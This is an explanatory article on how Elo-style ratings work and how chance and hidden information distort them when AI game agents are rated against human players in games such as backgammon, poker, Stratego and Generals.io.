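# Rating AI game agents against humans with Elo-style systems in games with chance and hidden information

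## How Elo ratings work and why cards and hidden hands complicate them

An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength at a competitive game. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. Arpad Elo, a physics teacher in Milwaukee and a strong chess player, devised the system for chess. The US Chess Federation introduced it in 1960, and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970, according to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*. Football, baseball and basketball have since borrowed it, as have researchers who want to compare people with the AI agents they build, which are programs that choose their own moves in a game.

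A win in chess is decent evidence of better play, because both players start from the same position and can see the whole board. In poker, backgammon or Stratego, a win is weaker evidence, because the cards or dice may have favoured the winner, or the loser may have had to guess at something the winner knew. People still compute Elo ratings for these games, using the same arithmetic as in chess.

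### The formula and one game worked through

Call the players A and B and their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected score of A, which is the average result the ratings predict, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A 100-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76%, according to the chess figures Edelkamp (2021) quotes in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, as Berg (2020) notes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a player rated 1600 has the same expected score against one rated 1500 as a player rated 2600 has against one rated 2500.

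After the game each rating moves by an amount proportional to the surprise:

$$R'_A = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is A's actual score, and K, the K-factor, determines how far one result can move a rating. FIDE's *Rating Regulations* (2023) set K at 20 for most established players rated below 2400.

Suppose A is rated 1600, B is rated 1500, and K is 20 for both. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, A gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points and rises to 1607.2, while B falls to 1492.8. If B wins, A loses 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points and falls to 1587.2, while B rises to 1512.8. If they draw, A loses 2.8 points.

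The upset moves the ratings nearly twice as far as the expected win, and this difference keeps the ratings in line with the results. If A does score 64% against B, then at the starting ratings 64 wins would earn A 460.8 points and 36 losses would take away 460.8, so on average nothing changes. If A scores better than 64%, it gains more points than it loses, and the gap widens until the prediction matches the results.

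### The model underneath

Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo about chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The model gives each player a positive strength π and sets the chance that player i beats player j at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

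Setting a player's strength to $\pi = 10^{R/400}$ gives the Elo formula. A 1600 player has a strength of 10,000 and a 1500 player about 5,623, so the 1600 player's expected score is 10,000 / (10,000 + 5,623), or about 0.64, as before.

In this model odds multiply, which matters a great deal for AI agents. If A is a two-to-one favourite over B, and B is a three-to-one favourite over C, then A must be a six-to-one favourite over C. On the Elo scale the gaps add, about 120 points plus about 191, so a rating list can compare players who have never met. But the rule that odds multiply is a strong assumption, and it fails wherever playing styles matter, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites an analysis of matches among roughly 200 chess programs in which the Bradley–Terry model fitted poorly, even though chess has no dice or hidden pieces.

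Elo used the normal (bell-shaped) curve, but *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) notes that almost everyone now uses the Bradley–Terry version instead. The two versions differ little for ordinary rating gaps. For a 400-point lead, the table in FIDE's regulations, which matches the one in Elo's book, gives the favourite an expected score of 0.92, while the Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.91. Above 735 points, the table rounds the favourite's chances to 100%, while the formula still gives the underdog a little over 1%.

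*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) identifies Elo's update rule as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. Each game moves both ratings in the direction that would have made the observed result more probable. Because the step size never shrinks, the ratings keep fluctuating even when the players have stopped improving. Plain Elo also gives no margin of error for a rating, which the later systems Glicko and TrueSkill add.

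### What Elo took for granted

The system gives each player one number. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player's performances follow a bell curve around an average, and set its standard deviation at 200 rating points. He defined performance in a single game as "all the judgments, decisions, and action of the contestant". He allowed for random circumstances, which he compared to the atmospheric disturbances that throw off an astronomer's measurements, but he treated them as influences on how well someone plays. In a card game, a pair of aces can change the result without changing anyone's judgment.

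Elo's system also assumes that both players start equal, which is not quite true even of chess, because White moves first. In about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more, Berg found that White scored about 0.04 more per game than the ratings predicted, an advantage worth about 35 rating points. This matters little in chess because players alternate colours and the advantage is small and constant. A deal of cards can also favour one player, but the advantage is often much bigger and changes with every hand. Edelkamp notes that in Skat, a German card game for three in which each player gets ten of the 32 cards, nearly anyone can win with a hand that is certain to win, and a much weaker player can beat a much stronger one with good enough cards.

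The remaining assumption is that the result reflects how well each player played. This assumption is the most likely to fail in games with chance or hidden information, and each of these undermines it in a different way.

### Chance and hidden information are different things

Chance means random events that no player controls, such as card deals, dice rolls and random maps. Hidden information means facts about the game that some players know and others do not. A game can have either one without the other, but card games usually have both, so the two are easy to confuse.

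Backgammon involves chance but no hidden information, since both players see every checker and every roll. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games for AI research, represents random events as the moves of an extra player named "chance" and lists backgammon as a game of perfect information with chance events. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) estimates the "combinatorial weight" of chance in backgammon at 0.52, meaning that slightly more than half of the branching in a typical match, measured in logarithms, happens at dice rolls and the rest at players' decisions. This figure does not measure how often the luckier player wins.

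Stratego, by contrast, has hidden information but no dice or other chance. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and the opponent sees only their backs until a piece fights and its type is revealed. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of possible arrangements above 10³³. Poker has both chance, from the shuffle, and hidden information, in the face-down cards. Far less is hidden than in Stratego, since a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands.

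Some games combine chance and hidden information in less familiar proportions. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid under fog and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) studies a version in which the only chance event is the server's draw of the map and starting positions. Information is hidden because of the fog and because both players move simultaneously.

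Hidden information distorts ratings less obviously than chance does, but it can produce plenty of upsets even in a game with no dice. A chess player can look for the best move and play it every time, but a Stratego player who always hid the Flag in the same corner would soon lose it there. Good Stratego players therefore vary their choices at random, and sometimes the opponent happens to guess the choice. Sokota and colleagues give this as a reason why competent Stratego players beat top players more often than they would in a game like chess, and it is partly why they planned a 20-game series for their test against a champion.

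The formula still works in these games. A backgammon site can feed wins and losses into it and get ratings that predict average results, and a player rated 100 points higher is still expected to score 64% of the points. But the gap no longer shows how much of the weaker player's 36% came from skill rather than luck. Detecting the gap also takes more games, as Edelkamp warns about card games.

### Putting an agent on a human scale

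Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Elo told Badger Chess (1982) that he had kept the general features of the older American scale to avoid confusing people, and that his contribution was to give meaning to the differences. A rating based only on games between programs therefore doesn't measure how well a program would play against people, even if the number looks like a grandmaster's. Straka and colleagues report that an averaged copy of their neural network was rated 65 Elo points above the latest copy, on average. That gap describes games between the two copies, and both could still lose badly to a good human.

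Placing an agent on a human scale means connecting it, through actual games, to people who have ratings, so that the rating gap between the agent and a person predicts how they would do against each other. A win rate against another program is meaningful only to readers who know that program. For example, Sokota and colleagues built an agent for *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game, that beat the best earlier bots, but those games do not show how it would do against strong people. A human rating predicts this, even for people the agent has never faced.

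The direct way to rate an agent against humans is to have it play rated humans. It can join a ladder, a public online ranking that matches players automatically and updates their ratings after each game. Straka and colleagues did this for Generals.io and collected 1,069 rated games against people. An agent can also play a match against one rated person, using that person's rating as the reference point. Elo's method calculates the agent's rating by adding the opponents' average rating to the rating difference that corresponds to the agent's percentage score.

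The agent Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), it won 16 games and lost 4 against the top player on the chess.com list, who was rated 2318. A score of 80% corresponds to a gap of 241 points, which would put Obscuro at about 2559 on that list. This estimate is imprecise because a 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from roughly 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a gap of about 45 to 485 points. Elo wanted at least thirty games before trusting a rating of this kind, and FIDE refuses to rate matches in which one player is unrated. If an agent wins every game, the calculation gives no finite gap.

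An agent can also be rated indirectly, through opponents that have played people. On the Generals.io ladder, an earlier program, zero v3, had reached the top 25, and the new agent beat it 22–1. That result alone would suggest a rating about 540 points above zero v3's, even if the new agent had never played a human. The inference depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply, and results in the same paper allow a rough check. Zero v3 won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, a hand-written program, which is odds of about 1.2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 22 makes the new agent about a 27-to-1 favourite over Human.exe, with an expected win rate of 96%. The new agent won all 13 of their rated games, which is consistent with that estimate but would also be consistent with a true win rate of 80%.

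One reason to distrust longer chains is that a 100-point gap between programs may not mean the same thing as a 100-point gap between people. Berg found that when people play chess across a wide rating gap, the lower-rated player does somewhat better than the formula predicts, while among chess engines rated above 2900, the lower-rated engine does worse than predicted. A chain that runs through several programs before it reaches a human can therefore make the estimated gap between the agent and the human too large or too small.

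Evidence on how well Elo-style ratings work in these games comes from theory, simulations, records of human games, public ladders and set matches against experts. In a simulation, researchers can fix the players' true strengths in advance and check whether the ratings recover them, which is impossible with real people. Ladders and matches bring agents and people into the same games. An agent on a ladder faces many opponents of mixed ability, while an agent in a match faces one or a few whose strength is well known.

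## What luck does to the link between rating and win probability

Some deals are so lopsided that skill makes no difference to the result, but more often a good hand only makes winning easier. Elo ratings work poorly with the first kind of luck and fairly well with the second.

### When a coin flip settles some of the games

Suppose a coin flip decides a share c of all games and skill decides the rest. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, did this to real chess records, replacing a share of the results with random ones to get a benchmark for games like poker. If E is the stronger player's expected score from skill alone, that player wins a fraction E of the skill-decided games and half of the coin flips:

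$$P = (1-c)E + \frac{c}{2}$$

Suppose a player has a true lead of 400 points, meaning the lead that ratings would show if the game had no luck. E is then 0.909. If coin flips decide half the games, P is 0.5 × 0.909 + 0.25, or about 70%. Someone who sees only the results and converts that win rate back into a rating gap with the usual formula, $400\log_{10}(P/(1-P))$, will get 151 points.

The same calculation for other leads and other amounts of luck gives these measured gaps:

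| True gap | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 49 | 24 |
| 200 | 143 | 92 | 45 |
| 400 | 248 | 151 | 72 |
| 800 | 327 | 186 | 87 |
| Unlimited | 338 | 191 | 89 |

Small gaps shrink to roughly 1 − c times their original size. Large gaps shrink proportionally more, because even a perfect player loses half the coin flips. Win rates therefore can't exceed 1 − c/2, which limits measured gaps to $400\log_{10}((2-c)/c)$, or 191 points when c is 0.5. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would do less damage, since it would only bring ratings closer together.

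This makes it difficult to measure the strength of a very strong AI agent. At c = 0.5, an agent 800 points better than its opponent wins 74.5% of games, and one 400 points better wins 70.5%. The 400-point difference between the two agents, which would be very large in chess, changes one result in 25 here.

### Gaps that no longer add up

The cap also breaks the rule that odds multiply. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Each pair has odds of three to one, so Elo predicts nine to one for A against C, or 90%. But if coin flips decide half the games, a player who wins all the others still wins only 75% overall, so A can do no better against C than against B.

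The error also appears below the cap. If A is truly 200 points better than B, and B is truly 200 points better than C, with c again at 0.5, then A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time. Elo multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C 74% of the time, but the actual figure is 70.5%.

If agent A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C equally often, Elo places A 191 points above B and C 191 points below B. With B at 1500 and K set to 20, A gains about 2 points for beating C and loses about 18 for losing to it. If A also wins 75% of its games against C, it loses an average of 3 points per game at these ratings, even though it is playing no worse than before.

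Where A's rating stops falling depends on its opponents. If we hold B's and C's ratings fixed for simplicity, A settles 191 points above B when it plays only B, and 109 points above B when it plays each of them half the time. When it plays only C, it settles level with B, even though it beats B three times out of four. A ladder that pairs players of similar rating limits the problem, but an agent far better than everyone else has no similar players to be paired with.

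None of this happens when the formula for win probability is right. In *Ratings*, Zare and Stocks (2001) assumed that each backgammon server's own formula was accurate. They calculated that someone on FIBS, the First Internet Backgammon Server, who played five-point matches only against opponents 300 points stronger would average less than one point below their true rating. So the dependence on opponents comes from the cap, not from luck itself.

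Coin-flip luck also leaves fewer distinct skill levels between the best and worst players. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes a measure that Elias and colleagues devised in 2012, the length of the longest possible line of players in which each wins at least 60% of games against the next. It suggests 10 to 15 players for chess and two or three for the dice game Yahtzee. The coin-flip model gives a similar pattern. In a game without luck, a 60% win rate requires a lead of 70 points, so a line of ten players spans about 634 points. When c is 0.5, the same win rate requires a true lead of 147 points, so a population spanning 634 points supports a line of only five. When c is 0.75, it requires 382 points, and the line falls to two.

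A narrow range of ratings is still poor evidence of luck. In *ELO on luck based games*, a 2026 discussion on the Board Game Arena forum, Retired Actuary and other players compared ranges across many games. One wrote that nobody can keep a rating above 500 in Hearts, despite millions of games played, but also gave a range of 324 to 509 for Kulami, which has no luck or hidden information. Another pointed out that competent tic-tac-toe players would all have about the same rating. Ratings also depend on who plays whom. Duersch and colleagues note that if good players meet only good players and bad players only bad ones, the best bad players can end up with ratings similar to those of the best good players.

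### When the deal only tilts the odds

A mediocre hand of cards rarely makes skill irrelevant. It is more like starting a chess game a pawn down. To model this, let the deal add H rating points to one player's lead for a single game. If D is the true rating gap, the chance of winning with that deal is

$$P(\text{win} \mid H) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(D+H)/400}}$$

H changes with every deal. Suppose it follows a bell curve centred on zero, so that neither player gets better cards in the long run, with a standard deviation of 400 points. That is a lot of luck, since about one deal in three gives one player an advantage of more than 400 points.

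A player with a true lead of 400 wins 91% of the time on a neutral deal. A deal worth +400 raises the chance to 99%, a gain of 8 percentage points, while a deal worth −400 cuts it to 50%, a loss of 41. Good and bad cards are equally common, but bad cards hurt the favourite much more than good cards help, so the favourite wins 78.7% of the time averaged over all deals.

Statisticians face the same problem in medical trials, where patients differ in unmeasured ways, and they have an approximation for it. Averaging a logistic curve (the S-shaped curve in Elo's formula) over normally distributed shifts gives nearly the same curve with a gentler slope. The slope is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.346\sigma^2}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the shifts in natural log-odds. Bolker quotes the constant 0.346 from a textbook in *estimation of intercept in binomial glmer*.

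Dividing by 400 and multiplying by the natural logarithm of 10 converts rating points to log-odds, so 400 points of hand luck makes σ equal to 2.30. This multiplies the slope by 0.594. The formula's constant of 400 should therefore become 400/0.594, or about 673, which predicts a 79.7% win rate for the player with the 400-point lead. The exact average win rate is one percentage point lower.

The approximation can't be perfect. Parzen, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *A Generalized Linear Mixed Model for Longitudinal Binary Data*, state that the averaged curve is in general no longer logistic, and Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern (2016), in *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, explain that a shrunken logistic curve is exactly right only if the shifts follow a special "bridge" distribution. For ratings the error is small. In this example a constant of 700 fits slightly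 better than 673, and the table sets its predictions beside the exact averages and the coin-flip model:

| True gap | No luck | Random hands, exact | Elo formula with constant 700 | Coin flips, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 65.5% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 70.5% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 74.5% |

When two players are 100 rating points apart, the two kinds of luck give almost the same win probability. At 800 points, the probabilities differ by 20 percentage points, because a player with a large enough skill advantage can win despite a bad hand but not despite a losing coin flip.

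With random hands, rating differences also nearly add up again. If A is 400 true points above B, and B is 400 above C, the favourite wins 78.7% of the time in each pairing. Multiplying the odds predicts that A beats C 93.2% of the time, close to the exact 94.3%. With coin flips at c = 0.5, the same calculation predicts 85.0%, but the exact figure is 74.5%.

A site running a game like this doesn't need to change the constant of 400, which Duersch and colleagues call an arbitrary normalisation that they kept because people are used to it. With that constant, the ratings bunch together, so a true gap of 400 shows up as about 227, but the predictions stay about as accurate. The constant matters when comparing a rating gap in a card game with one in chess. Real games have different slopes. In *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) fitted a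 slope to online Ludo that corresponds to a constant of about 500.

When the site knows the cards, it can go further and use them in the prediction. Chakraborty, Maitra and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games*, do this for the card game rummy, placing the rating gap and the difference between the starting hands in the same exponent:

$$B_1 = \frac{A}{1 + 10^{-(\alpha D_R + \beta D_H)}}$$

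$D_R$ is the rating gap, $D_H$ is the gap in hand scores, and the constants α and β set how much each counts. The formula divides the two players' combined final score, A, into a benchmark for each, so it predicts points rather than wins. But it shares the hand-advantage model's idea that a player dealt worse cards should have an easier benchmark. The formula depends on a good measure of hand strength, and it can't correct for luck that arrives later, such as the cards drawn during play.

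Most card games probably contain both sorts of luck. One could find out which dominates by looking at games between very unequal players. If the favourite's win rate levels off well short of 100% as the rating gap grows, something like a coin flip is deciding some of the games.

### Losing to a good guess

Hidden information also causes upsets, because good players have to vary their choices at random. In a simplified version of Stratego, one player might hide the Flag in the left or right corner, and the other might have time to attack only one. If the hider chooses left 60% of the time, an attacker who notices will always go left and win 60% of games. The hider's best protection is to choose each corner half the time, and the attacker then wins half the games regardless of either player's skill.

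If a guess like that decides a quarter of the games between two strong players, the coin-flip formula applies with c = 0.25, even though the game has no dice. The best player in the world will then lose one game in eight to wrong guesses alone.

But this c depends on how the players play, unlike the randomness from shuffling a deck, which is a fixed property of the game. An agent that always attacks left will win more than 50% of the time against a hider who favours left, but an opponent who catches on can hide the Flag on the right and win every time. An agent that attacks each corner equally often can't be exploited this way, but it guesses correctly only half the time, even against the most predictable hider. The gap between the same two players can therefore grow or shrink depending on how much the stronger one tries to exploit the weaker.

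A strong agent can also limit how much it randomises. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Obscuro chooses among at most three moves and plays a single move unless its calculations suggest that randomising is safe.

The amount of guesswork varies even between versions of one game. Barrage Stratego gives each player 8 pieces instead of 40, and Sokota and colleagues played 50-game series in it partly because its results are more random than those of the full game. The full game doesn't seem to put a low ceiling on win rates, at least against mixed opposition, since their agent won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Under the coin-flip formula, a 95% win rate is possible only if c is 0.1 or less, but 40 games is a small sample, and the record is also consistent with a c as high as about a third.

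### How many games it takes to see an edge

Both luck and guessing push win rates towards 50%, and small edges take a great many games to detect. After n games between well-matched players, the standard error of the win rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A result passes a two-sided 5% test when it lies 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For an experiment to pass that test 80% of the time, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

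$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.4}{P - 0.5}\right)^2$$

A player who wins 55% of games needs about 780 games to show it. At 52% the number is 4,900. These figures assume that the games are independent and have no draws.

The number of games needed to detect a player's edge, meaning their win rate above 50%, is inversely proportional to the square of that edge, so halving the edge quadruples the number of games. In a game without luck, a player with a true lead of 100 rating points wins 64% of the time, and detecting the lead takes about 100 games. It takes about 400 if coin flips decide half the games, and about 1,600 if they decide three-quarters.

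Some published game counts are much smaller, usually because they are based on a less demanding standard. Duersch and colleagues calculate how many matches the better player needs for a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. That takes 5 matches at a 67% win rate, 71 at 54%, and 1,405 at 50.9%. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, a summary of the same group's later results, gives about 100 games for a poker player one standard deviation better than the opponent. That implies a win rate of around 53.4%, and an experiment to detect that edge would need about 1,700 games. After 100 games, the weaker player has roughly a one in four chance of being level or ahead.

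Ladder ratings carry the same noise. Zare and Stocks estimate that on FIBS, the rating of a player with constant ability varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 42 points, and is more than 97 points too low 1% of the time.

### Longer matches

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to play longer matches and count only who wins each match. A player who wins 55% of single games wins 57.5% of best-of-three matches, 59.3% of best-of-five and about 69% of best-of-25. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) shows that, for closely matched players, best-of-three multiplies the rating gap by 1.5 and best-of-five by 1.875. For long matches, the multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the number of games.

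The same two people can be 35 points apart on a list that rates single games and about 140 apart on one that rates best-of-25 matches. Both lists are correct, but their rating gaps aren't directly comparable.

Longer matches also don't reduce the number of games an experiment needs, because recording only the winner of each match discards the score. Detecting that 69% match win rate takes only about 50 matches, but 50 best-of-25 matches contain roughly 1,100 games, and 780 would have been enough if the experimenter had recorded the result of each game.

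Backgammon servers have to rate matches of many lengths on one scale. Kalinyaprak (1998), in *FIBS formula question/comment*, quotes the rule that FIBS used for a match to n points:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D\sqrt{n}/2000}}$$

In backgammon, a player with a 100-point rating lead has a 52.9% chance of winning a one-point match and a 60.2% chance of winning a 13-point match, under a formula that multiplies the lead by the square root of the match length. The square root would make sense if longer matches simply had proportionally more independent games. But the doubling cube lets players raise the stakes during a game, so a five-point match can end after one or two games.

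In the same discussion, Jim Williams tested the rule on about 40,000 matches between experienced players and found that longer matches helped the favourite much less than the rule predicted. One-point and three-point matches both had an effective length of 1.6 points, and five-point matches had an effective length of 2.1. A player with a 200-point rating lead therefore had a 57% chance of winning a one-point match, where FIBS predicted 56%, and a 58% chance of winning a five-point match, where FIBS predicted 63%. Gary Wong had separately fitted several thousand one-point matches played by a program called Abbott and got an effective length of 1.5, close to Williams's 1.6. David Montgomery thought it implausible that a three-point match took no more skill than a one-point match, and suggested that people play three-point matches badly.

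Match length has a larger effect in a far larger collection of matches. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference* covers 3.3 million matches and compares players by PR, a measure of how serious their errors are according to computer analysis. Players with a 10-point PR advantage win between 59.7% and 73.4% of matches, depending on length. If those figures belong to the one-point and 13-point matches at the two ends of its range, the effective rating gap is about 2.6 times as large in the longer match. Under the FIBS square-root rule, it would be 3.6 times as large. On either set of data, using that rule to predict an agent's results in long matches from its results in short ones would make the agent look too strong.

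## Starting ratings and the K-factor

A rating system has to give new players a rating before they have played anyone. The number is arbitrary, since only differences between ratings matter. But if a new player joins an existing pool with the wrong rating, correcting it distorts the other players' ratings.

A bot with a true strength of 2000 that enters a ladder at 1500, where every player has K = 20, will gain about 500 points before its rating settles, all from its opponents. A correctly rated 1500 player who is beaten by the bot in its first game loses 10 points, but would lose only 1.1 if the bot were rated 2000. If the bot enters at 1000, that player loses 18.9 points, and the bot eventually takes about 1,000 points from the pool. On a ladder of 10,000 people, that averages a tenth of a point each, although the bot's first opponents bear most of the loss at the start. On a research ladder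 with 50 people, it averages nearly 20 points each.

Bad starting ratings can distort a rating list over many years, as FIDE's list shows. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) found that players with a 200-point rating lead scored 68%, while FIDE's table predicts 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against players rated near 1400, while the table predicts 8%. Between 1000 and 2000, differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the rating differences.

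Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, mainly blames the formula that sets first ratings. Underrated newcomers took points from established players, who then became slightly underrated and took points from their next opponents. From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points. Luck explains both the gains and the losses, because when a first rating is based on a handful of games, the lowest ratings tend to be too low and the highest too high. Young players' quick improvement could explain only the gains.

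In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a player rated 1500 moved to 1700. It also changed the formula for starting ratings.

### Ways to choose the first rating

The simplest method is to start everyone at the same rating and adjust it based on results. The backgammon server FIBS was starting everyone at 1500 by 1993, according to help text that Lucifer (1993) posted to a newsgroup in *About FIBS rating*. Board Game Arena starts players near the bottom of its scale. In the forum discussion with Retired Actuary, one player explained that people hate watching their rating fall from 1500, and that on other sites some open new accounts when it does.

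Other systems wait for a few results and then calculate a first rating. One way is to average the results, counting each win as the opponent's rating plus 400 and each loss as the opponent's rating minus 400, but beating a very weak opponent can then lower the average. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) describes a replacement in which a win never lowers a rating and a loss never raises one. US Chess uses this method for a player's first few events.

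A performance rating is instead the opponents' average rating plus the rating gap implied by the newcomer's percentage score, as in the Obscuro example. For a perfect score, FIDE's table sets the gap at 800 points by convention.

FIDE's current rule pulls a new player's first rating towards a prior guess about newcomers in general. A player needs at least five games against rated opponents. FIDE then adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, calculates a performance rating from the real and imaginary games together, and limits the first rating to 2200. The English Chess Federation adds one imaginary draw.

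Suppose a newcomer plays five opponents, all rated 1600:

| Starting method | Four wins, then a loss | Five wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start at 1500, K = 40 | 1575 | 1615 |
| Average of results, ±400 | 1840 | 2000 |
| Performance rating, FIDE's table | 1840 | 2400 |
| FIDE's rule with two imaginary draws | 1815 | 1966 |

One extra win adds 560 points under the plain performance rating and 151 under FIDE's rule. Even 151 is far too much in a game with a lot of luck. A player who wins half their games has a one in 32 chance of winning the first five, so about 31 of 1,000 such newcomers would start at 1966.

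The last option uses no starting ratings. A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the results of all recorded games most probable. Sonas, in *The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge*, describes this kind of search in a contest to predict chess results, where competitors used it to find the ratings with the smallest error. This is useful for rating an AI agent because everyone's later games help determine how its first game counts, so its early opponents aren't left with a penalty for having played it early.

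A batch fit of this kind still needs a prior if an agent has won every game. It also revises old ratings whenever new games arrive, and people can't check their own ratings with a calculator. Unless it gives recent games more weight, it treats everyone's strength as constant, which is false for most people.

### The K-factors that organisations use

Most systems give newcomers a large K and reduce it later. FIDE uses a K of 40 until a player has completed 30 games, 20 while the rating stays below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. Players under 18 keep a K of 40 while they are rated below 2300.

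For players rated below 2650, FIDE also treats any rating gap larger than 400 points as exactly 400, which gives the favourite an expected score of 0.92. At K = 20, a chess agent that beat everybody would therefore gain at least 1.6 points per win, however weak its opponents were. In a luck-heavy game where even the best player wins only 75% of the time, a dominant agent would lose points on average against those opponents.

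US Chess adjusts K continuously. For players past their first eight games, Glickman and Doan give it as

$$K = \frac{800}{N' + m}$$

where m is the number of games in the current event and N′ is the "effective" number of earlier games. N′ is the player's actual number of games, up to a ceiling that depends on the player's rating R:

$$N^* = \frac{50}{\sqrt{0.662 + 0.00000739\,(2569 - R)^2}}$$

For players rated above 2355, the effective number of games is capped at 50. A player rated 1700 with 30 earlier games has an effective number of 20, so K in a four-game event is 800/24, or 33. For a player rated 2400 with hundreds of games, K in the same event is about 15. K never shrinks towards zero because the formula is based on the assumption that a person's old games gradually stop being informative, and sooner for weaker players.

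Board Game Arena uses a K-factor of 60 for a player's first ten games, 40 for the next ten and 20 after that, according to a user's reform proposal in Board Game Arena's *Ways to improve Elo/EAS for 3+ player and luck based games*. In the site's competitive Arena mode, K is always 40. The *help ratings* page of a word-game server with Scrabble dictionaries lists a K of 100 for games six to ten, falling to between 10 and 20 after 50 games, with the lowest values for the strongest players.

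The FIBS formula also takes account of match length. In the help text that Lucifer posted, the winner of an n-point match gains

$$4M\sqrt{n}\,(1-P), \qquad M = \max\left(1,\; 5 - \frac{e}{100}\right)$$

P is the winner's chance of winning, as the formula predicted it before the match, and e is the winner's experience, the total length of all the matches they have finished. The same formula gives the loser's loss, using the loser's own experience. In a one-point match between equally rated players, a player with no experience gains or loses 10 rating points, and a player with 400 points of experience gains or loses 2.

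### How unequal K-factors create and destroy points

When both players have the same K, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Otherwise, the total number of rating points in the pool changes. If a newcomer with K = 40 beats an equally rated opponent with K = 20, the newcomer gains 20 points and the opponent loses 10, so the pool grows by 10. If the newcomer loses, the pool shrinks by 10. Woolsey and Beadles (1994) explained to FIBS users that gains and losses there match only once both players have more than 400 experience.

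These effects cancel on average if the newcomer's rating is right. An underrated newcomer wins more often than predicted and so creates points, which protects its opponents. The program GNU Backgammon reached about 2100 on FIBS. A program that strong has to gain 600 points if it starts at 1500. If K were always the same for both players, its opponents would lose 600 points in total. With the FIBS multiplier, experienced opponents lose about 280 by a rough calculation, because the program makes most of its climb while its rating is moving faster than theirs.

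But a permanent difference in K can distort a whole rating list. In 2009 FIDE used K = 15 for players who had never reached 2400 and K = 10 for those who had. In a letter published with Nunn's *Nunn on the K-factor* (2009), the Polish grandmaster Michal Krasenkow said he thought this difference was the main cause of decades of rating inflation. This is plausible because improving players gained more points than their stronger opponents lost, but Krasenkow gave no measurements.

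Rating floors also create points. On Board Game Arena, a player at 100 can't drop any further, so an opponent who beats them gains points that nobody loses. US Chess adds points deliberately, giving a bonus to players who do much better than expected in an event. An agent's rating can therefore rise because the whole pool has gained points, even if its play hasn't changed.

### How K sets noise and memory

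Suppose a player of constant strength plays even games against correctly rated opponents, and let x be the error in the player's rating. Near equality, each rating point changes the expected score by ln(10)/1600, or about 0.00144. A player overrated by x points scores about 0.00144x less per game than predicted, so on average the next game removes K times that amount from the rating. The result also contains luck, which we can call ε and treat as +½ or −½ with equal probability. The error after the game is

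$$x' = (1 - 0.00144K)\,x + K\varepsilon$$

The first term is the part of an old error that still remains. Each game removes the same fraction of what remains, so the error halves after ln(2)/(0.00144K) games, or roughly 480/K.

The second term adds fresh noise with a variance of K²/4 per game. The noise stops growing when the correction removes as much variance as each game adds. If V is the variance of the error, this happens when

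$$2(0.00144K)V \approx \frac{K^2}{4}, \quad\text{so}\quad V \approx 87K$$

The noise in a rating therefore has a standard deviation of about the square root of 87K, which is 29 points at K = 10 and 59 at K = 40. Playing more games does not reduce this noise.

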